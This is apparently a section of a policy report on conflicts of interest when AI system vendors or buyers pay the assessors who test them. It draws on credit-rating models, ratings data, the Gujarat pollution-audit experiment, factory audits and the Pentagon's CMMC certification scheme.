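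Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, derive a condition of the same form. In their model, half of all investments are good and never default, while the rest are bad and default with a known probability. The agency posts a fee, examines the investment and receives an imperfect signal of its quality. It then shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer decides whether to pay for it and publish it. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one.

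Investors punish a dishonest agency by ignoring its later ratings, but they can detect the lie only if the investment defaults. Let *e* be the chance that the agency's signal is right, *d* the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *R* the future profits the agency would lose. An agency that has received a bad signal will still offer a good rating when:

fee > *e* × *d* × *R*

Here the chance of exposure is *e* × *d* instead of *q*. If the signal is right 90% of the time and a tenth of bad investments default, that chance is 9%. An agency with £2 million of future profits at stake would therefore inflate a rating for any fee above £180,000.

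Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the rating agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. An inflated rating raises only the price that trusting investors will pay, so issuers will pay a higher fee for one when there are more trusting investors. The model therefore implies more rating inflation in a boom, when investors are less careful and defaults are rare.

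The model also assumes that after a default, investors can always tell whether the agency lied, which the economists call somewhat extreme. That assumption would be generous for AI, because two honest assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the drone camera by including different amounts of haze, so the army would struggle to prove that either one had been dishonest. Bias may also be unconscious, as Brundage and colleagues point out in discussing auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit. An assessor who believes that a convenient mix of haze is the right one won't consider the damage to its reputation.

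### Repeat business and other services

*B* includes the profit from anything the client might buy later. If the assessor makes £60,000 profit from one test and expects no more work, honesty is more profitable once *q* exceeds 3%. If the vendor plans to bring back an updated camera every year for five years, *B* is £300,000 and the threshold rises to 15%. Vendors that frequently retrain their models therefore give an assessor more repeat work and more reason to please them.

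Bolton and colleagues find that a rating agency is more likely to inflate ratings for issuers who return often or bring large issues. The market for rating mortgage securities had many such clients. In a US Securities and Exchange Commission sample of subprime mortgage deals that Bolton and colleagues cite, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. An agency that offended one of them could lose a substantial part of its income.

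Rating agencies also sold consulting, including advance assessments of how they would rate a planned product. Suppose the camera's assessor expects another £500,000 in profit from selling training data or engineering advice to the vendor. *B* rises to £800,000, so honesty pays only if *q* exceeds 40%. An assessor that told the vendor how to fix the camera would also be criticizing its own work if it then failed the camera.

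Income from other clients adds to *L* and makes honesty more attractive if those clients would drop an assessor caught giving a false pass. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models this discipline for a single agency whose reputation depends on its record. According to Bolton and colleagues' summary, the agency has less incentive to tell the truth when more of its business comes from rating complex products. A firm's total income from other services is therefore a poor measure of its conflict of interest. The buyer needs to know how much of the firm's income comes from the vendor under assessment.

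### Assessor shopping

Assessor shopping means seeking several assessments, or sounding out several assessors, and using only the most favorable. It can mislead the buyer even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a bad camera has a 10% chance of passing an honest test because the sample of pictures happens to suit it. A vendor commissions three independent assessments and shows the army only the best. The camera then fails only if it fails all three, so its chance of passing is:

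1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

The bad camera now passes 27.1% of the time, and with seven assessors it would pass more than half the time. A reader who doesn't know about the hidden reports will take the published one as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose half of all cameras are bad and a good one passes 90% of honest tests. The chance that a camera is bad is then 10% after it passes a single test, but 21% after a pass chosen from three tests.

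Issuers could shop for ratings because they usually paid an agency only if it issued the rating. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, as saying that the market does not know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals." *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* models a market in which outsiders cannot tell whether an issuer approached an agency and received an indicative rating. An army that receives one favorable report likewise cannot tell whether the vendor bought only that assessment or hid two others.

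Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) isolate the effect of shopping by assuming that agencies report truthfully. Their main result, as Bolton and colleagues summarize it, is that noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop at the expense of naive investors. For example, suppose the drone camera's true miss rate is 1.2%, slightly over the contract's limit of 1%. If honest tests used 1,000 independent vehicles each, their results would typically vary by about 0.34 percentage points either way, and the best of three would average about 0.9%, a pass. With 12,000 vehicles in each test, the typical variation would fall to 0.1 points and the best of three would average about 1.1%, still a fail. A vendor therefore gains most from shopping where tests are small or difficult to score.

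The calculations above treat the assessors' errors as independent, but firms that use similar pictures and methods tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, model shared mistakes with a method from reliability engineering. In their model, a common cause sometimes leads every reviewer to miss a fault, and otherwise each may miss it independently. Suppose the camera has a 5% chance of fooling all three assessors through a common cause, and each assessor still has a 10% chance overall of passing it. Showing only the best result then raises the camera's chance of passing to 19.2%, compared with 27.1% if the errors were independent.

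Shared mistakes also make it less effective to require a pass from all three assessors, an obvious defense against shopping. If their errors were independent, a bad camera would pass all three 1 time in 1,000. With the common cause, it passes about 1 time in 20, and hiring more assessors of the same kind cannot reduce that rate below 5%.

A vendor can also change the product or the claim until it passes. Bolton and colleagues call a similar practice in finance another form of shopping. An issuer with a poor rating splits the investment into safer and riskier parts, making the safer part just good enough for the top grade. The camera's vendor could ask for a narrower definition of light haze, which would drop the haziest recordings from the test. A narrower claim is legitimate if the army understands what the new definition leaves out and uses the camera accordingly.

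### Assessors who compete for clients

Bolton and colleagues find that competition between rating agencies can make ratings less useful. In their model, two honest agencies produce more information than one, but the issuer can discard the worse rating. When the agencies disagree, the issuer publishes the good rating and charges a price that only trusting investors will pay. Two honest agencies therefore create less total benefit than one honest agency, though more than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

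Requiring every issuer to buy ratings from both agencies would remove this disadvantage. Each agency would then earn its fee whatever its verdict, the issuer could not shop for a favorable rating, and investors would see all the available information. Competition also does harm only if enough investors take ratings at face value. If every investor correctly allowed for hidden reports, the issuer would gain nothing by shopping.

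Competition also affects the incentive to inflate ratings. A second good rating is worth less to an issuer than the first, so each of two agencies can charge less for an inflated rating than a monopolist could. But each also has less future profit to lose, so the net effect depends on whether the fee or the future profit falls proportionally more. Suppose a rival's arrival cuts the camera assessor's *B* from £300,000 to £150,000. If *L* falls from £2 million to £1.5 million, a *q* of 10% is enough to keep the assessor honest, down from 15%. If *L* falls to £800,000, the required *q* rises to almost 19%.

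These results do not make a good case for giving one firm all military testing. The model treats the accuracy of each agency's signal as fixed, so it leaves out any improvement in methods that competition might bring, and AI assurance is young enough for such improvements to matter. The results do show that a buyer who lets vendors choose among many assessors should find out which assessors each vendor approached.

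### When reputation restrains an assessor

Rating agencies argued that they had to be rigorous because their business depended on their reputation. Whether reputation keeps them rigorous depends largely on how visible their mistakes are. In *Believe Only What You See*, Elamin models an agency that rates products indefinitely. If nobody can ever verify a rating, no equilibrium exists in which the agency reveals what it knows. If investors can verify ratings with any probability above zero, a sufficiently patient agency will reveal everything. Elamin uses this difference to explain why agencies rated ordinary bonds well and complex securities badly.

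In a two-period version of their model, Bolton and colleagues assume that an agency caught inflating ratings in the first period loses its profits in the second. Nothing deters it from inflating ratings in the second period, because it has no later business to protect. In the first, it is honest only if it values the next period's profits more than 1 ÷ (*e* × *d*) times as highly as its current profits. That is about 11 times with a signal that is right 90% of the time and a 10% default rate. An established firm might value a long future that highly, but a startup that needs the next contract to survive or an assessor about to leave the market probably would not.

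An assessor with a good record may still give biased verdicts. In the model by Mathis and colleagues, a rating agency may first build its reputation with accurate ratings and then exploit it by selling inflated ones. The better its reputation, the more investors believe those ratings. Mathis and colleagues recommend replacing the issuer-pays model with a "platform-pays" model.

The value of a rating agency's reputation also changes with economic conditions. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro say it depends partly on fee income, default rates, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. Similar changes could affect an AI assessor. A surge in orders would raise the profit from passing systems quickly, and careful work would cost more if rivals hired away the assessor's best engineers.

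Outside information can make reputation a stronger incentive by exposing mistakes sooner. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) models investors who trade on credit risk after an agency publishes its rating, which produces a public price. A more informative price makes rating errors easier to see and gives the agency more reason to be accurate. The drone camera has no such price, but monthly checks of mission footage could serve the same purpose. If they raised *q* from 10% to 20%, the assessor with £300,000 at stake would face an expected loss of £400,000 and would do better to fail the bad camera.

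An assessor might also demonstrate its independence by publishing harsh verdicts that nobody requested. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) find that unfavorable unsolicited ratings improve an agency's reputation because they show investors that it can resist inflating. But the agency can also charge issuers more by threatening unfavorable ratings for those that refuse to buy one. A run of unfavorable reports can therefore reflect honesty, pressure on vendors to become clients, or both.

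The economists Cole and Cooley call much of the regulatory concern about issuers paying for ratings "a distraction." Other models give this view some support. Shopping for ratings misleads investors even when every agency is honest, and in Bolton and colleagues' model the harm requires trusting readers. Bolton and colleagues note that rules restricting fund managers to highly rated investments can encourage that trust. A military rule that accepted any outside pass could have the same effect on officials. Even so, payment determines part of *B*, and the case for more careful readers gives no reason to think *B* is smaller.

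### A buyer that wants a pass

When the military hires the assessor, *B* is the business that the program office, which manages the contract, could withhold. Suppose the office needs the drone camera in service by spring and also plans to order tests of several other systems. If a harsh verdict would cost the assessor £300,000 in profit from those orders, honesty is again more profitable only if *q* exceeds 15%.

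The program office can also shop for a favorable verdict. It might commission three reports and forward only the most favorable to the approving official, in which case a bad camera would again pass 27.1% of the time. It could also have the model tested without its operators, or exclude the haziest recordings. Its manager has a similar incentive, because delivering on schedule brings a reward now, while a failure in the field may come after the manager has moved to another post.

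Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence on a four-step scale according to who controls the auditor. The lowest grade is for review by the organization itself, the second is for review by another team in the same reporting line, and the third is for review by an outside firm that the audited organization pays. The top grade is for an auditor that another party appoints and pays, and that has enforceable rights of access. An assessor working for the program office could receive the top grade by this standard. But if the office's own schedule depends on the verdict, a careful buyer would treat the office as one of the organizations under audit and let someone else appoint the assessor.

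Other military customers want an accurate verdict, such as a unit that will fly with the camera or a central testing body with no delivery date to meet. They may give more work to an assessor who finds serious faults, which would give the assessor a financial reason to fail a bad camera even if *q* is zero. But if the army investigates false passes and never checks failures, a cautious assessor has reason to fail a good camera with a borderline score.

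Paying a fixed fee in advance weakens the link between verdict and income, but it can also weaken the assessor's incentive to work carefully. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers would pay up front. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, upfront payment removes the incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for the best rating unless agencies must disclose every rating. If accuracy takes effort that the client cannot observe, an agency that has already been paid will do as little as possible, and its signal will be no better than a coin toss. Bolton and colleagues also acknowledge that the prospect of repeat business could bring back the incentive to please. A military office that pays a fixed fee therefore still has to check how the assessor did the work and who decides on the assessor's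 next contract.

Vendors can influence assessors even without paying them. Brundage and colleagues observe that assessors of the most advanced AI depend on good relations with developers for access to future models, and may avoid findings that could jeopardize it. Lost access counts toward *B* no matter who pays the assessor. Brundage and colleagues list other funding sources, such as insurers, regulators and industry-wide levies, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

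### A simulation of evaluators that depend on developers

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated what could happen when an evaluator earns money from the AI developers it evaluates. Their market has six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers, and each run lasts 40 monthly rounds. In some runs, fixed rules determine every decision, while in others, language models choose how the developers invest, how the regulator responds and where the funders put their money.

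For the comparison, the researchers turned the evaluator into a company that charged developers for each submission. Developers could submit several times per round (up to 10 in the runs with language models) and keep their best score. Paying developers also received early information about how new benchmarks would be scored, and some had extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions. The arrangement has a real precedent in Meta, which privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, before releasing Llama 4.

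The researchers had 30 rule-based runs but only two matched pairs of runs with language models. In the rule-based runs, the paid arrangement seemed to increase market concentration, though chance could easily explain the difference (*p* ≈ 0.20). With language models, concentration fell in both pairs, and the leading developer's market share dropped by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

The researchers had also expected customers to move toward developers that invested more in safety. One fictional developer, Apex, gained 8.1 percentage points of market share on average, but the share of its budget spent on safety fell by 2.2 points. The researchers attribute the gain to Apex being well placed to use the extra submissions and early information, regardless of its attitude to safety. Average safety spending across all developers also fell slightly.

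The gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction with the products did widen, as expected, in both pairs, by 0.011 and 0.008. Dave and colleagues treat this as a sign only of the effect's direction, since two pairs cannot establish its size. They also removed the usual delay in publishing scores, which gave repeated submissions the greatest chance to inflate the scores.

The simulated evaluator scores every submission by the same method and never chooses to pass a bad product to keep a client. Scores are inflated because developers choose their best result and learn about tests in advance. The simulation is therefore relevant to assessor shopping and privileged access, but it does not test the condition *B* > *qL*. It also omits competing evaluators and any effect of an evaluator's record on trust in its scores. Dave and colleagues say it is unclear how their findings on public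 and private benchmarks would apply to defense procurement, where evaluations are often classified and there may be no public leaderboard.

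## Evidence from credit ratings, pollution audits and factory inspections

Researchers in several industries have checked paid assessments against more reliable evidence, such as later defaults or a second set of measurements. When the assessed company pays, it usually also chooses the assessor, and assessors compete for its business, so few studies can separate the effects of these three conditions.

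### When S&P began to charge borrowers

Until July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the largest rating agencies, charged investors for its corporate bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the change. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid, but rose to the same level after the switch. A general improvement in the bonds would have raised both agencies' ratings, so it cannot explain why the gap closed.

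The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. According to Jiang and colleagues, that lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. That pattern makes the change of payer the best explanation. However, the comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974.

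*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a more recent comparison with a similar result. Strobl and Xia studied two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

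Repeat business also seems to affect ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer agency relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds. The results could mean that agencies are reluctant to upset old clients, but they also fit the explanation that old clients have learned how to present themselves well.

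### Top grades for bundled debt

The agencies made much larger errors with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and pay investors in order of priority. Losses reach the top layer last, so it usually received the top grade, AAA. The agencies used models to estimate how large this layer could safely be. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA layer than its own main model supported.

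In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang reported that 84% of the agency's adjustments were upward, and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the share of a CDO rated AAA. The upward adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the lowest fifth, the AAA share averaged 42.6% under the model, but the agency granted 69.4%. In the highest fifth, the average adjustment was essentially zero.

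An analyst can have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager or extra insurance, but these did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later had more downgrades. The analysts' judgment therefore made the ratings less accurate than the model alone.

Issuers paid for all these ratings, so the study cannot show what an investor-paid agency would have done. Issuers also had considerable power over which agency they used. They could run the agencies' software for free before asking for a rating. If an issuer's bank and an agency disagreed about assumptions, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to a competitor.

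Competition probably made the errors worse. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDO ratings before the crisis, reports that AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers had simply hidden their worse ratings, the layers with both ratings should have been safer. The agencies also raised their results above what their models produced when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. A second top grade was therefore poor reassurance, since one agency might have relaxed its standards to match the other.

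Bias can also vary within a single firm. Duflo and colleagues cite another study by Griffin and Tang, in which an agency's surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The same clients paid for both teams' work, so the source of payment cannot explain the difference. The surveillance team may have been more accurate because it was less involved in sales, but it may also have had better information because it monitored the CDOs after their launch.

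The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer payment. It found that higher ratings were associated with fewer defaults over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. This is compatible with Griffin and Tang's finding, because an agency can rank investments in the right order and still grade all of them too generously. But a fund that may buy only AAA debt depends on the level of the grade as well as the order, as does an army with a fixed limit on missed vehicles.

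### A third agency enters the market

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested whether more competition improved ratings, as many regulators expected, by following the growth of Fitch, long a much smaller agency than Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. From 1995–2000 to 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 30% to 36% in finance and insurance. This uneven growth let Becker and Milbourn compare industries where the older agencies faced a lot of new competition with those where they faced little.

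As Fitch's market share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields. S&P's ratings also predicted default less accurately. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with speculative grades, the riskier half of the scale, were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment grades, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

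Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch rated. Becker and Milbourn suggest instead that competition reduced the older agencies' expected profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations. Because Fitch did not enter industries at random, they also looked for other causes, but found no sign that it had grown faster where demand for debt was rising or defaults were harder to predict. The results also held when they used only Fitch's 1995 market share to predict its later growth.

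Other economists dispute the finding. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but accounted for unobserved differences between industries in another way, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Differences between industries could also explain why ratings predicted defaults less well, so the effect of competition on corporate ratings remains unsettled.

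### Evidence that reputation restrained the agencies

Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, concluded that reputation influenced agencies more than conflicts of interest did. They compared about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P with the prices of the issuers' bonds. If an agency delayed a downgrade to please a client, investors would usually notice the issuer's trouble first, and the bond's price would fall well before its rating did. An agency that cared more about its reputation would try not to lag behind the market.

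This result is compatible with the evidence from 1974, because Covitz and Harrison studied when agencies changed their ratings and Jiang and colleagues studied how high the agencies set them. An agency could give a bond a slightly generous rating at first and still downgrade it promptly when its price fell.

The result also does not carry over easily to CDOs. Corporate bonds had market prices that could expose a late downgrade, but banks sold CDOs privately to investors who often had little reliable information. This fits Elamin's model, in which reputation disciplines a rating agency only if someone can verify its ratings.

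### Rating reform and the assigned-rater proposal

After the reforms that followed 2008, issuers still chose and paid the rating agencies. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies can sell to the companies they rate, as Duflo and colleagues note. It also told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, and later regulations separated agencies' sales staff more strictly from their analysts.

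Senator Al Franken had proposed a more fundamental change. Under his amendment, a board overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, would have assigned an agency to give each new structured security its first rating. Issuers would still have paid for that rating but could no longer have chosen the agency. The Senate passed the amendment in May 2010, but the final act replaced it with a requirement to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 and did not adopt the system, so there are no data on how assignment would have changed American ratings.

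Closer supervision may have made credit ratings less lenient even while issuers continued to pay for them. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016 by S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS, a smaller agency. DBRS appeared to use lenient ratings to compete for business, but the paper also reports that agencies were less inclined to inflate ratings for market share when regulatory pressure increased.

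### The dispute over private-credit ratings

US insurers hold many private loans, which are made by investment funds rather than banks. An insurer must hold less capital against a highly rated loan, so it can gain from a generous rating even though it will lose money if the borrower defaults. Many of these loans have private letter ratings, which only the issuer and selected investors can see.

In 2025 the agencies began to argue in public about how reliable these ratings are. Scope Ratings (2026), a rival agency, has collected press coverage of the dispute for the EU's financial markets regulator. Articles in the *Financial Times* describe a study by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sets standards for US state insurance regulators and has an office that assesses securities. Private ratings averaged 2.74 notches (steps on the rating scale) above that office's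 assessments. The gap was 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. Of the 109 securities that moved from an NAIC assessment to a private rating in 2023, 80% received a higher grade and 4% a lower one.

These figures may exaggerate the bias. An insurer has most reason to buy a second opinion when it thinks the first was too harsh, and nobody has shown that the NAIC's assessments were right. Fitch used the study to criticize smaller agencies, and one of them, Kroll, called it "statistically unsound". The NAIC withdrew the study in May 2025 for further editing. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, nevertheless warned that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give favorable ratings.

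Egan-Jones, the agency that received the most criticism, says that investors pay for most of its ratings. In 2024 its roughly 20 analysts issued more than 3,600 ratings, about 180 each. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the firm could "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". Egan-Jones replied that it has a superb record. It had earlier said that its privately rated debt defaulted far less often than its ratings implied.

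Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who must hold highly rated debt but want more income would welcome such upgrades. Who pays therefore matters less in this market than what the payer gains from a high rating. The choice of agency matters too, because the NAIC must treat a given grade the same whichever recognized agency issued it. A program office under schedule pressure is in a similar position to these investors.

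### The Gujarat pollution-audit experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant studied by Duflo and colleagues normally hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and sent its report to both the plant and the state regulator. The audit rules described in the study were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and firms that filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

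Audit prices suggested that the rules were not working. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up results.

Duflo and colleagues ran their experiment with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected about half, 233 plants, for a new system with four parts:

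- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- **Central payment:** A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Rechecks:** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

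Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants that had stayed under the old system. These results did not affect anyone's pay, and the researchers did not send them to the regulator. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

The old system had produced a great deal of false information. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, and that 73% emitted between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had been keeping their emissions just below the limit, the colleges' measurements would have clustered there too.

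The estimates for all pollutants together imply these approximate results:

| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Colleges' readings within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not eliminate them. For particulate matter, auditors still reported readings just below the limit at 39% of plants, while the colleges reported such readings at 14%.

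Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in 2009 and fifteen in 2010. These firms reported higher pollution in plants under the new system than in plants under the old one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors. Comparing each audit with its recheck gives less certain evidence within firms, because there were far fewer of those pairs (*p* = 0.12).

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

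The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties help explain why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits gave the worst polluters a reason to act because the regulator was likely to punish them.

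### What the Gujarat experiment cannot separate

Under the new system, every plant had a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and rechecks, and the audit fee was almost twice the old price. The experiment shows that these changes worked together, but it cannot separate their effects, so it does not show that changing who paid the auditors would have worked alone.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a central fund paid auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. If the regulator added only rechecks, auditors would still win clients by being known as lenient. If it only raised the fee, auditors could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. The experiment did not test these predictions separately.

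The evidence about accuracy pay, which began a year after the rest, is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started, with no similar jump under the old system. All the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change between the two years could have contributed. Rechecks may have had a separate effect. At plants under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

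They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. The benefit figure depends mostly on uncertain assumptions about the harm from pollution. Two years may also be too short to see how auditors would adapt. For example, the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

In Gujarat, auditors had a reason to lie because the plants they audited chose and paid them. Price competition added to that incentive, since an audit firm that had already agreed on a report's contents could offer a lower price by not taking the measurements.

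### Factory inspections

Clothing brands and other large buyers often require audits of their suppliers' factories for problems such as unsafe conditions or excessive working hours. The buyer pays for some audits, and the supplier pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 such audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did.

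Payment was not the only influence on what auditors reported. They also reported fewer violations when a member of the team had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men. The effect of previous visits suggests that familiarity can make auditors more lenient regardless of who pays, and the effect of training suggests that some auditors miss problems.

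The researchers did not assign payers at random, and they had no second team, like the colleges in Gujarat, to measure the true number of violations. Factories that pay for their own audits might also differ from the others in ways the researchers could not observe. The study is therefore good evidence that verdicts vary with who pays, but weaker evidence of how much bias payment causes.

### Company-paid testing that people trust

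In the United States, manufacturers of electrical products choose and pay the laboratories that certify them, and safety officials and buyers widely trust the results. Underwriters Laboratories, the best known, began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who wanted accurate tests because they paid for fire damage. A manufacturer whose product starts a fire can also face a costly lawsuit.

Public rules also support the system. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many kinds of workplace equipment to be certified by a laboratory it recognizes. These laboratories must be independent of the manufacturers, test against recognized standards and inspect factories after certification. OSHA also audits the laboratories.

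Detailed standards leave less room for a favorable interpretation. For example, a second laboratory can measure the temperature of a heater's casing and compare it with the same limit. Factory inspections make it harder for a manufacturer to submit a good sample and then sell something worse. In the earlier condition *B* > *qL*, these arrangements raise *q*, the chance that someone will trace a false pass to the laboratory. But widespread trust does not establish how often laboratories make errors, and the case does not show that payment has no effect.

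*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine US systems for auditing high-risk industries. For radio devices, private assessors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge the assessors. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it.

Public bodies generally did more of the assessment where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain or a failure could badly harm outsiders. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any of the nine systems worked, so their comparison shows where governments rely on private assessors but not how accurate those assessors are.

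## Vendor-paid cybersecurity certification in defense contracting

The Pentagon already has a program in which defense companies choose and pay their own assessors, although it covers cybersecurity rather than AI performance. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a company may have to show that it protects sensitive government information before it can win a contract. In July 2026, the War Department (2026) suspended its plan to make outside assessments a standard requirement, so the program is also a test of whether a military buyer will keep such a system once it slows purchases.

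### Who needs a certificate

The required level depends on the information a company holds. DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) describes three:

| Level | Information held | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company itself |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself, or an outside firm if the information is critical to national security |
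| 3 | The same kind of information, for the highest-priority programs | The same 110, plus 24 more | An outside firm, then a government team |

The 110 requirements come from a NIST standard. Under one of them, companies must disable user accounts that go unused for a set period.

About 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. The Pentagon planned to introduce the requirement in phases. In the first phase, program managers mostly ask for self-assessments. The second was due to begin on November 10, 2026, and under it companies holding the more sensitive information would have needed an outside assessment to win a contract.

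### Choosing, paying and accrediting the assessor

A company that needs an outside assessment hires a firm of its choice from a public list. The Pentagon estimates that each assessment costs about $105,000, according to *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). The firm sends at least two certified assessors and, if the company meets the requirements, issues the certificate itself. The company needs a new certificate every three years.

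A nonprofit called the Cyber AB, the program's only accreditation body, decides which firms may do this work. Its contract with the Pentagon is "no-cost", meaning the Pentagon pays it nothing, so it charges the assessment firms application and activation fees. The Cyber AB therefore has a financial reason to authorize more firms. The rules require it to show the Pentagon its plans for raising revenue.

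Each candidate firm must pass background checks, a review of foreign ownership and a government assessment of its own cybersecurity. The federal regulation *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* (eCFR) sets the rules on conflicts of interest. Nobody may help assess a company they have advised on preparing for CMMC in the past three years. Directors and employees who leave the Cyber AB must stay out of CMMC work for one year. Everyone in the program must disclose conflicts in writing and avoid even the appearance of one. The Cyber AB itself has been criticized over conflicts of interest. In 2021, several of its directors also worked as cybersecurity consultants, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021).

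These rules cover consulting more thoroughly than repeat business. The three-year bar applies to advice given before an assessment, so only the general duty to avoid conflicts would restrain an assessor who hoped to sell advice afterwards. The section also does not limit how many times a company can rehire the same firm. Such a limit might not be enough, since Gujarat's did not stop false reports.

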